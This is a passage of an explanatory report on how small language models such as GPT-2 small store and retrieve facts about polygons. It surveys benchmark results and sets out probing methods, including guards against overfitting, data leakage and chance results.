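# How small language models represent geometric facts: evidence from probes and features

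## What is a geometric fact, and where could a language model hold it?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and estimates which word is likely to come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody writes facts into the program, but many trained models continue "A triangle has" with "three", so something in the parameters must link triangles to three. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, try to find such links and describe their form.

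Small models (here, those with up to about 4 billion parameters) are convenient to study because a researcher can run one on an ordinary computer and record every number it computes. No published study appears to trace a fact about polygons through one small model from input to answer. Some of the available evidence concerns shapes, but more concerns numbers or general facts, and part of it comes from larger models.

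Researchers also speak of the "geometry" of a model's representations, meaning how its internal vectors lie relative to one another in space. This sense is separate from geometry as the study of shapes, but the two can be confused. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that tiny networks arranged their vectors in patterns resembling uniform polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of regular polygons, although the training data contained nothing about shapes.

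### Definitions, classifications and derived facts

A geometric fact is a statement about shapes that is true by definition or by proof. "A triangle has three sides" is true by definition, so anyone who denied it would be misusing the word "triangle".

"A square is a rectangle" is a classificatory fact, meaning that it places one class of shapes inside another. It is true because a rectangle is a four-sided figure with four right angles, and every square fits that definition, though not every rectangle is a square. Such facts also depend on convention. In everyday speech, "rectangle" often means a rectangle that is not a square, and textbooks disagree on whether a trapezoid may have two pairs of parallel sides, so whether a parallelogram is a trapezoid depends on the textbook.

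Derived facts need an argument. The interior angles of a polygon with n sides sum to (n − 2) × 180 degrees. To see why, pick one corner of a convex polygon and draw a straight line to every corner that is not its neighbour. The lines cut the polygon into n − 2 triangles, and the angles of each triangle sum to 180 degrees. A hexagon splits into four triangles, so its angles sum to 720 degrees. (The formula also covers polygons with dents, though the cuts then take more care.)

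A model could produce "720" as the sum of a hexagon's interior angles in degrees either by memorising the pair "hexagon, 720" or by taking six, subtracting two and multiplying by 180. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes connections that belong to a concept's content (a bachelor is unmarried) from contingent facts about the world (Marie Curie was a physicist). It reserves the term "principled understanding" for a model that no longer relies on memorised facts but on a compact mechanism that connects them. A polygon's number of sides is part of its concept, as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. Angle sums could in principle reveal a compact mechanism, but training on ordinary text probably does little to produce one, since only a handful of angle sums appear often and they are easy to memorise.

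Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the same parts of a model recall both conceptual and contingent connections. If they are right, findings about cities and physicists should help us understand how models recall facts about polygons, but none of their examples tests this on a geometric fact.

### Why these facts are useful, and why they are awkward

Geometric facts are convenient to study. Their truth value is certain and does not change with time, whereas "the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco" was false in 1900. The answer is a small whole number, and false versions are easy to write. Six polygon names, from triangle to octagon, and six numbers, from three to eight, give 36 sentences of the form "A triangle has three sides", of which 6 are true and 30 are false. Each name and each number occurs in exactly one true sentence and five false ones, so no single word is enough to tell whether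 a sentence is true. The set also contains many minimal pairs, in which a true and a false sentence differ in one content word.

The main drawback is that there are only six names. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that they fit to a model's internal numbers without changing the model. If the six names have linearly independent vectors, a linear probe with 768 adjustable weights can reproduce any six side counts exactly, even if the counts are shuffled among the names before fitting.

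The names are also a problem. "Hexagon" comes from the Greek for six angles, "pentagon", "heptagon" and "octagon" follow the same pattern, and "triangle" starts with its number. Of the six common names, only "square" has no obvious number in it. A model that links "hex" to six might therefore answer correctly without representing sides. Side counts alone also can't distinguish sides from corners, because a polygon has the same number of each. "Pentagon" is also ambiguous, since in news text it often means the American defence department.

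### One sentence inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a good running example because it is tiny by current standards and researchers have examined it closely. It has 124 million parameters, according to *GPT-2*, the model card from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but excluded all Wikipedia pages, so the model did not learn about hexagons directly from Wikipedia's article on them.

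Suppose the input is "A triangle has three sides." The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* gives a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A space counts as part of the token after it, so " triangle" mid-sentence and "triangle" at the start of a text are separate entries. The example has six tokens: "A", " triangle", " has", " three", " sides" and the full stop. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of properties researchers have found inside models, shows " triangle", " rectangle" and " circle" as single tokens.

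A rarer name can be split into several tokens, and the model then has to assemble the word's meaning from them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies this process by artificially splitting words that are normally one token, and by default it measures at the last piece. Its main model, Llama 2-7B, is larger than the small models considered here, but measuring at the last piece makes sense for GPT-2 too. GPT-2 processes text strictly from left to right, so its representation at the first piece of a split "hexagon" can't include information from the later pieces.

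The model next looks up each token's vector, a list of 768 numbers, in a table called the embedding, which has one row per token. The embedding contains about 38.6 million numbers, close to a third of the model. The model then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. At this stage the vector for " three" is identical in "A triangle has three sides" and "A rectangle has three sides", so it does not yet contain any information about which sentence is true.

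Twelve layers follow, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes a "query" for the current token and "keys" for that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the content at the key's token the head adds to the current vector. A head at " has" could therefore fetch information from " triangle". Heads cannot use later tokens, so the vector at " triangle" contains no information from the " three" that comes later. The truth of a sentence may depend on a word even after the number, since "A square has two" may end in "diagonals", which is true, or in "sides", which is false. A comparison of true and false sentences therefore has to use activations at or after the word that determines whether the sentence is true.

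The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It expands the 768 numbers to a larger set, typically four times as many, suppresses the weak values and projects the result back to 768. Beckmann and Queloz describe the feed-forward part as the main place where a model recalls facts. In their idealised example, some weights respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and others then add "in San Francisco" to the vector. They cite intervention studies which suggest that recall typically happens at the token that names the subject. If recall works the same way for polygons, GPT-2 small would add something like "three-sided" at " triangle", before any later word makes the number of sides relevant.

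No layer replaces the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for each token the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Leaving aside some rescaling, the final vector for one token in GPT-2 small is

x₁₂ = x₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a₁₂ + f₁₂)

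where x₀ is the embedding with its position, and aᵢ and fᵢ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer i. Information that an early layer writes therefore tends to survive. How reliably it survives is less clear. Beckmann and Queloz write that a layer only adds and never erases, while Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components clear earlier content by writing its negative. A side count that a probe can find in layer 3 need not still be there in layer 12.

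After the last layer, the model compares each token's vector with every row of the embedding table and turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. The vector at " has" is used to predict the next token, and if the model completes the sentence correctly, " three" gets the highest probability. The vector at " three" is used to predict the token after it.

The numbers a model computes for one token at one layer are called the token's activations at that layer. Standard software returns them after the embedding and after each of the 12 layers, so this six-token sentence yields 78 vectors, or 59,904 numbers. Activations exist only while the model processes the text, but its parameters remain afterward. A model can hold a fact permanently, in parameters that tend to produce a certain pattern of activations, or temporarily, in the pattern itself. Most methods for studying facts examine the activations.

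### Directions and superposition

One might hope that a single one of the 768 numbers stands for "three-sided". In language models that seems to be rare, and single numbers usually respond to several unrelated things. The working assumption of much of the field is that properties correspond to directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector d, and the score of an activation x along it is the sum of the products x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … over all 768 positions. On this assumption an activation is a weighted sum,

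x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

in which each property has its own direction aᵢ and a strength zᵢ. Neuronpedia lists one direction partway through GPT-2 small under the automatic label "polygon or geometric shape descriptors"; it pushes the model's output towards " shaped", " triangular" and " rectangular". Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few such directions.

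A score on a direction may track the amount of a gradable property such as loudness. For a thing or an all-or-nothing property, Beckmann and Queloz take the score to reflect how strongly the text brings it to mind. On their reading, a middling score for "rectangle" on a triangle direction would mean that the word brings triangles to mind to some extent, not that a rectangle is partly a triangle.

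A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a model of English needs to represent far more properties than that. A model can fit in more properties than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network trained to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present at once, the network kept only the two most important. When each was rarely present, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. This caused interference, where activating one property slightly activated others. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

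Interference limits what a probe can recover. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between storing properties along directions and being able to read them back with a linear probe. A linear probe with weights b for property i returns z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + …, so every other active property whose direction overlaps with b distorts the reading. If at most k properties are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k when any method of reading is allowed, but Garg and colleagues prove that it must grow almost with the square of k when the reading is linear. The theorem concerns reading all the stored properties accurately, and it doesn't establish how many properties GPT-2 small stores relative to its dimensions. Still, it means that a failed linear probe for side counts would be weak evidence that the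 side counts are absent.

### Answering, containing and using

If a model completes "A triangle has" with " three", that alone supports a claim about its behaviour, that it answers correctly. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) tests this behaviour with two text questions about the polygons from triangle to octagon. All 13 models scored 100% when asked how many sides a named shape has. When asked to name the shape with a given number of sides, 11 of them scored 100%, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 67% and called a heptagon a hexagon. The models handle images as well as text and include GPT-4o, so the scores do not show what small models can do.

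A language model can complete a sentence about geometry correctly using only simple rules about words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers amounts to word-pair statistics plus rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". One such rule, with " triangle" as A, " has" as B and " three" as C, can correctly continue "A triangle has". The rule contains no concept of a side and wouldn't help the model recognise that a three-sided figure is a triangle.

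A separate claim is that the information can be read from the activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) gives the usual reasoning, which is that an accurate probe for a property suggests that the network's activations encode it. The network in that paper processed sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and the probes recovered the state of the board. No single move in the input reveals the whole board, so a successful probe is evidence about what the network has computed. The side count of a triangle, by contrast, requires little computation, because the embedding of " triangle" already identifies the word, and the word fixes the number. A side-count probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless it exceeds a baseline, the score that is reachable without the model's computation.

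The most demanding claim is that the model uses the information, because activations may contain a side count that no later layer uses. Beckmann and Queloz, drawing on recent philosophical work, hold that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour and helps explain its success. Testing this requires an intervention, which changes the activations during a run. Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model made by Anthropic. When researchers fixed its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the feature. The result shows that later layers respond to that direction, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use because the change was so far outside the normal range. A closer test for polygons would shift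 the vector at " triangle" along a side-count direction by no more than the usual distance between a triangle and a hexagon, and then check whether " six" becomes more likely than " three" while unrelated predictions stay the same.

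## Do small models answer questions about shapes correctly?

It makes sense to check that a model can state a fact before looking for that fact in its activations. Vicidomini (2026) warns in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that activations for a task the model cannot do yield only noise, which is easy to mistake for a complicated representation.

Models of about 7 billion parameters pass tests of how many sides shapes have. Nobody appears to have published results on the same questions for models below 4 billion parameters, so the evidence on small models comes from related tasks, most of them harder. Recent small models can probably give the number of sides of common shapes, but this is an inference from the results for larger models.

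### Polygon names in larger models

In the text-only test in *Forgotten Polygons*, all 13 models correctly answered all six questions about side counts, such as "How many sides does a hexagon have?" Only two models made any mistakes on the six questions about names, such as "What is the name of a 6-sided polygon?" Of the ten models whose sizes the paper lists, eight have 7 billion parameters, one has 8 billion and one has 13 billion. The paper gives no size for LLaMA-3.2, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo.

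A perfect score on six questions is weak evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that answers such questions correctly 80% of the time would still get all six right in about one run in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 13 perfect side-count scores are stronger evidence together, since they amount to 78 correct answers out of 78. However, those answers are not fully independent, because several of the models share an underlying language model and all of them answered identically worded questions.

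The two models that failed on names made different mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 confused the heptagon with the hexagon and called a square a tetrahedron, which has the right number but is a solid with four faces. G-LLaVA named only half the shapes and several times answered "regular polygon". The paper prints the question once with the word "regular" and once without it. If the prompt included "regular", G-LLaVA was repeating part of the question, which tells us little about what it had learned about shapes. The wording also matters for the four-sided shape, because "square" is the right name only if the polygon is regular.

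Both of these models have 7 billion parameters and use the language model Vicuna. Math-LLaVA, which also uses Vicuna but has 13 billion parameters, named all six shapes. Smaller models may name shapes less reliably, but the three models also differ in their later training, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Names are harder than side counts, probably because a model asked how many sides a heptagon has only needs to produce a common number word, while the reverse question requires the rare word "heptagon". *Forgotten Polygons* compares the results with Google Books N-Grams, a record of how often words appear in digitised books. Triangles and squares appear far more often than the other shapes, and the heptagon appears least. The paper suggests a "possible correlation" between word frequency and performance. The text-only errors support this only partly, because LLaVA-1.5 missed the common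 square as well as the rare heptagon. The paper's main example, GPT-4-Turbo's trouble with heptagons, comes from the image test, and GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on the text questions. If frequency does matter, the heptagon's side count is the one a small model is most likely to lack.

The same systems do much worse with pictures: shown heptagons, 10 of the 13 named the shape correctly at most 1% of the time.

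### Number facts in older small models

The most relevant scores for a model like GPT-2 come from *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which introduced NumerSense, a set of sentences that are each missing one number word. Geometry items, such as "A cube has six faces" with "six" removed, make up 11.7% of the set. The model ranks 12 number words, including "no", and gets an item right if the correct word comes first. Random guessing would succeed about 8% of the time.

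BERT and RoBERTa, the main models in the study, can fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so Lin and colleagues put each number in the gap and ranked the completed sentences by how well GPT-2 predicted them.

On the core set of 1,131 sentences, GPT-2 got 30% right, BERT-Large 38% and RoBERTa-Large 46%. People who could not look anything up scored 90%. Further training on about 10,500 similar sentences raised RoBERTa-Large to 54%. These figures cover all topics, not only shapes, although Lin and colleagues describe performance as poor in every category. The results give reason to doubt that GPT-2 reliably knows side counts, but they are weak evidence about newer models of similar size, which were trained on much more text. GPT-2 may also have had some of the information even when it answered wrongly, since the correct number was among its top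 three choices 67% of the time.

Some correct answers in such a test may reflect a model's default number rather than knowledge of the shape. Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the template "all [x] have [number] sides" and averaged the models' predictions. BERT-Large gave "two" an average probability of 28%, and "three" and "four" 13% each. RoBERTa-Large also favoured "two". No ordinary polygon has two sides, so this default would lower a model's score on polygon questions. For "a [x] usually has [number] legs", BERT-Large's default was "four", which is right for dogs and tables but wrong for birds.

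The models' answers also sometimes changed when the wording changed in ways that shouldn't matter. BERT correctly filled a gap in a sentence about wheels with "four", but switched to "two" when the researchers inserted the word "round". After they added sentences with similar adjectives to the test, GPT-2's score fell from 30% to 25% and RoBERTa-Large's from 46% to 36%. A polygon test should therefore include several wordings, because a model that gives six sides for "a hexagon" may give another number for "a flat hexagon".

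### Problems that need more than recall

A model may state a fact about a shape correctly and still fail to use it in a problem. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with additional training to follow instructions. The model had to find the perimeter of the region containing a nonagon, a polygon with nine sides, and everything within one unit of its edge. The boundary of this region consists of nine straight pieces joined by arcs. The model instead introduced a pentagon and gave its perimeter, 5 × 2 = 10, as the answer. This single failure on a competition-style problem doesn't show that the model would answer "How many sides does a nonagon have?" incorrectly.

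Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Geometric Structures?*, tested the simpler step of identifying how the parts of a figure relate. Their benchmark, GeomRel, describes a figure in words and asks a multiple-choice question about it. One example is how AB and BC relate in a triangle ABC with its right angle at B. They are perpendicular by the definition of a right angle. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly defined the hypotenuse as the side opposite the right angle, but still named BC as the hypotenuse and concluded that the lines were not perpendicular.

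The smallest model in the study, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, is about twice the size of the largest models this report counts as small. It averaged 48% on the basic questions, compared with 29% for random guessing and 72% for five graduate students. It scored 63% on lines, 51% on shapes and 30% on angles. Its average fell to 35% on the advanced questions, which combine several conditions or add more complex figures, compared with 28% for guessing. The students averaged 48% on these, about the same as GPT-4o, so low scores on the advanced set partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The "shapes" category also includes questions such as whether a point lies inside a polygon, but none about how many sides a named polygon has.

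*NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 2,500 elementary geometry problems in which every point has whole-number coordinates between −20 and 20. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The table gives some of the text-only results for two small models and a much larger one.

| Task | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct |
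|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two figures has the larger area? | 69.2% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Do three points lie on one line? | 44.0% | 61.0% | 78.0% |
| Is a polygon symmetric about the y-axis? | 54.0% | 52.0% | 97.0% |
| Find a midpoint, area or perimeter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Find where an angle bisector meets a triangle | 98.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Does a triangle fit in a semicircle, with its corners on the boundary? | 0.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% |

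On the questions about points on a line and polygon symmetry, the small models scored near 50%, which is what guessing would give if the two answers were equally common. The larger model did much better on both. This is some evidence that small models are worse at judging figures from coordinates.

The other results are harder to interpret. Abdullaeva and colleagues intended the problems to need no algebra, but one of their sample questions asks where the line through (2, 1) and (3, 0) meets the line through (−8, −1) and (9, 0). Most people would have to solve a pair of equations to find the answer, (10/3, −1/3). Low scores on the numerical tasks may therefore reflect difficulty with mental arithmetic.

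The scoring also counts an answer as wrong if it breaks the required data format or includes any reasoning, even if the mathematics is correct. A 3-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly on finding angle bisectors, while a model more than 20 times its size scored 0%, which is odd. A score of 0% on a yes-or-no question is just as odd, because guessing would do better. Formatting may explain both results, or the models may have given the same wrong answer every time. The published results also seem to contain a mistake, because the text-only scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are identical in all 13 columns to those of a different model that received full images.

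These tasks concern particular figures at particular coordinates, so a model could fail all of them and still complete "A triangle has" with "three sides". A model may also contain the relevant information even if it fails to put the answer into words, as the paper's probes of image encoders suggest.

### How the form of the test changes the score

Researchers can ask for a side count as a completion ("A hexagon has"), as a question, or as a choice between answers, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Completions suit a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but the model can write a true continuation that gives no side count, such as "A triangle has a base and a height." Questions suit models with instruction training, but a base model may not answer them. Vicidomini reports, as an informal observation, that the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B produced multiple-choice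 layouts or computer code instead of the conclusion when he gave it a few short logic puzzles.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of unexpected wording, but they make guessing easier and let a model's preferences among the options affect its answers. GeomRel includes the option "Cannot be inferred" and some questions for which it is correct. On the basic set, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct chose it for only 16% of those questions, so it usually asserted a definite relationship when the given information didn't establish one. The prompt also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 54% of the basic angle questions correctly with a plain prompt, 47% when told to think step by step, and 59% when given worked examples.

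The know-rate is a common way to summarise what a model can state. Vicidomini defines it as the share of facts that the model reproduces correctly in open-ended greedy completion, where the program always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation. In his version, the model may add at most eight tokens, and a fact counts as known if the expected word appears at the start of the continuation or after a space.

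Vicidomini measured the know-rate of 14 small models on 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of general facts such as people's mother tongues and the makers of products. The rates ranged from 26% to 42%, with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32%. These rates are not good estimates for facts about polygons, because many CounterFact items are obscure. Vicidomini reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B reproduces common facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, which are probably closer to "a triangle has three sides" in how often they appear in text. The know-rate matters for later analysis because true and false statements tend to separate less clearly inside a model when it can't reproduce the facts.

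Vicidomini calls the know-rate a lower bound, since a model may have learned a fact and still write something else in its first eight tokens. For polygons, a model could continue "A hexagon has" with "6 sides", which would count as wrong if the expected word were "six". He also advises against comparing know-rates across model families, because models differ in how they split text into tokens and how they phrase answers.

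The bound is not strict, because the scoring can also count wrong answers as right. A model that continued "A hexagon has" with "sixteen sides" would pass, because "sixteen" begins with "six". A model that continued "A triangle has" with "four sides, not three" would also pass. A polygon test would need to match whole words, accept numerals and check that the number refers to sides.

Another option is to let the model try several times. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) takes one greedy answer and five random samples for each of 4,000 general-knowledge questions. This catches some facts that a single greedy answer misses. The paper notes, however, that a failure means only that none of the six answers was correct, and that a success shows that the model can reach the answer, which is weaker than knowing it. This would be a serious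 problem for side counts, because a model that guessed at random from three to eight would be right at least once in six tries about two thirds of the time (1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67).

For the six common polygons, it would probably be better to compare the model's probabilities for the six number words in "A hexagon has ___ sides", much as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-2. This avoids unexpected continuations and sets the guessing rate at one in six. The researcher would also have to run the same sentence with invented shape names to find the model's default number. If the default were "four", a correct answer for the square would be weak evidence that the model has learned anything about squares.

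## Can the number of sides be read from a model's activations?

A probe could almost certainly be fitted to read the right number of sides from a model's activations. But it could fit wrong side counts to six shape names just as easily, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the model represents sides. A more informative test would fit a probe on some shapes and check whether it gives the right count for another. Nobody appears to have published such a test for polygons, but studies of other properties show how to run one and how it can mislead.

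### From sentences to a fitted probe

A researcher might start by writing 50 templates such as "She drew the ___", putting each of the six polygon names into every template, and labeling each of the resulting 300 sentences with its shape's side count. Templates with "the" are safer than templates with "a", because only the octagon takes "an". The words before the name also have to vary. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so "The triangle has" and "The triangle is" produce exactly the same vector at " triangle", and a template that differs only after the name adds duplicate data.

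The last token of a shape's name is the natural place to read what the model retrieves about the shape, because that is where the model first has the whole name. Neuronpedia lists a direction midway through GPT-2 small whose automatic label links the word piece "gon" to polygons, which suggests that GPT-2 splits at least some polygon names into multiple tokens.

Another option is to read the activations at the last token of a question, before the model has generated anything, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does. That vector summarises the whole prompt, but it is also only one linear step from the scores for the first word of the answer. After "The number of sides of a hexagon is", a probe might therefore detect the upcoming word "six" rather than a property of hexagons.

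Small errors in preparing the text can also change a probe's results. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a script that inserted the start-of-text marker twice for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger model. With the extra marker, the probe's AUC was 0.53, about the level of guessing. Both the AUC and the choice of layer changed after the error was corrected.

The program then runs every sentence through the model and stores the vector for the chosen token at each layer. For GPT-2 small, this gives 13 vectors per sentence, counting the embedding. The researcher usually fits a separate probe at each layer, not knowing in advance where the information will be easiest to read.

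If the six counts are treated as classes, the usual probe is logistic regression. It has a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each class i, and it converts an activation x into probabilities:

P(i | x) = exp(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

An automatic procedure chooses the weights that minimise the average of −log P(correct class | x) over the training sentences, usually with a penalty on large weights. For each sentence, this value is about 0.1 if the probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. With six classes and 768 dimensions, the probe has 4,614 adjustable numbers.

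If the side count is treated as a number, the usual choice is ridge regression. It predicts ŷ = w·x + b and chooses w and b to minimise

Σₙ (yₙ − w·xₙ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where yₙ is the side count in sentence n and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The standard score is

R² = 1 − Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² / Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Scores below 0 are possible on new data.

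A regression probe can predict seven sides even if its training data contained no seven-sided shape, because seven lies on the same scale as the other counts, whereas a classifier uses unrelated labels and can only predict counts it was trained on.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on data that wasn't used to fit it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* splits its questions into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Before fitting, it rescales the activations and compresses them to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. It computes both steps from the training parts only, so that the fit uses no information about the test data.

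### The closest published work

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) applies a similar method to numeric properties of people and other entities, such as year of birth. Its main example is Llama-2-13B, a larger model with 5,120-dimensional activations. The study uses regression to search the activation at one token of an entity's name for a few directions that predict the number well, and it finds them for six numeric properties.

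The regression predicts the model's answer for the number of sides, whether or not that answer is correct. This would be sensible for a small model that answers that a heptagon has six sides, since a probe fitted to the true count would treat six as an error. A researcher could fit both versions and compare them.

The method can also be applied to polygons, but with far less data. Thousands of people have known birth years, so a researcher can fit a probe on some and test it on others, but there are only six common polygon names.

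### Six points in 768 dimensions

A linear regression on two input dimensions can exactly fit any values at three points that are not in a straight line, just as a flat board can rest on the tips of three upright sticks of any lengths. With a fourth point, an exact fit is usually impossible. Each further dimension lets the regression match one more point.

A linear regression in 768 dimensions can fit any values at up to 769 points, provided that no point lies in the flat space through the others. The six polygon names supply six points. The side counts from three to eight can be assigned to them in 720 ways, including one that gives the triangle eight sides and the octagon three. With a negligible penalty, the probe fits every one of these assignments perfectly.

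Reducing the activations to 16 principal components wouldn't prevent this. Six points span at most five dimensions, so 16 components preserve all the differences between them.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained model. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network whose input depended on two hidden coordinates. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, even when the network's weights were random. Their other experiments use image models, but the same problem applies to GPT-2, because an untrained copy would also produce six different vectors for six different names.

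Using 50 templates increases the number of sentences to 300, but there are still only six shapes. Since 300 is still below 769, the probe could fit the training data even if every sentence were assigned a random number, provided the vectors are in general position.

Testing on new sentences helps only if the shapes in them are also new. If 300 sentences are split at random into 240 for training and 60 for testing, each shape appears in about 40 training sentences and 10 test sentences, so the probe can score well just by recognising the shape's name. If the researcher labelled every triangle sentence "eight" and every octagon sentence "three", the test score would probably be just as high.

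The size of this effect varies across studies. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, for the categories of words in its vocabulary. In a random split, 37% of the test words that belonged to a category had a variant of the same word in the training data. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, where guessing gives 0.5. This drop is modest, but most of those test words had no variant in the training data to begin with. In a random split of polygon sentences, every shape name in the test set would also be in the training set.

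*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a larger gap for questions about scientists, where several questions can concern the same person. One probe of a Llama model had an AUC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all the questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split. The paper notes that a second difference between the two tests may account for part of the drop. Another method's AUC barely changed on the same questions, from 0.917 to 0.908, so some probes seem to rely on repeated names much more than others.

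Leakage can also make a score too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When one member of a pair was in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 0.24, well below guessing, because the probe gave test items the labels of their near-copies. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 0.56. The same problem could occur with "A triangle has three sides" and "A triangle has four sides" if a random split puts them in different sets.

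### Predicting a shape the probe has not been fitted on

The most direct remedy is to leave out one shape, fit the probe on the other five, and predict the missing shape's number of sides. The researcher does this once for each of the six shapes. The training set must exclude every sentence about the missing shape, including those with "hexagons" or "hexagonal" if the hexagon is left out. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to word pairs such as "body" and "leg": if a pair is in the training set, no pair with any form of either word may appear in the test set.

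The table shows what two crude methods would predict for each missing shape. One always predicts the average number of sides of the other five shapes. The other uses only whether the shape's name ends in "gon", and averages the side counts of the remaining shapes in the same group.

| Missing shape | True count | Average of the other five | Using only "gon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
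| Square | 4 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Heptagon | 7 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Octagon | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| **R²** | | **−0.44** | **0.38** |

Predicting the average of the other five shapes scores below zero because leaving out a small count raises that average and leaving out a large count lowers it, so the predictions fall as the true counts rise. A probe would make the same predictions if the six vectors were all equally far from one another. It would fit the five training shapes perfectly and still predict their average for the sixth. The probe can do better only if some of the similarity between the vectors follows the side counts, for example if "hexagon" lies between "pentagon" and "heptagon".

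The triangle and the octagon are the hardest cases because each has a side count outside the range of the other five shapes. A probe that only distinguishes small counts from large ones might still do fairly well on the four shapes in between, so all six predictions are worth reporting along with the overall score.

A good score could also be luck. To check, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure for all 720 assignments of side counts to shape names. The p-value is the share of assignments that score at least as well as the true one. The true assignment is one of the 720, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/720, or about 0.0014.

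For ridge regression scored by R², the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, because the true assignment of side counts always ties with its reverse. Replacing every count y with 11 − y, so that the triangle has eight sides and the octagon three, changes the sign of each prediction error but not its size. If the researcher also tests all 13 layers of GPT-2 small and reports the best, a standard correction multiplies the p-value by 13. Even if the true assignment scored higher than every other except its reverse, the corrected p-value would be about 0.036. Six shapes can just about support a claim that the model orders polygons by side count, but only if the result is nearly perfect.

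Kutluozen and colleagues propose predicting the activations from the property, instead of the reverse, and measuring how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. In their simulation with 1,024 units, the property explained about 20% of the variation in an untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, although ordinary probes scored almost perfectly on both. For six polygon vectors, the average share explained over all 720 ways of shuffling the side counts is exactly 20%, because the vectors can vary around their mean in only five independent ways and the counts account for one of them. A share far above 20% would suggest that side count is a major difference between the names. A low share would be harder to interpret, since the model might arrange the counts along a curve.

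### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a well-known predecessor of shuffled labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and fitted the same kind of probe to these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so the probe could only succeed by memorising words.

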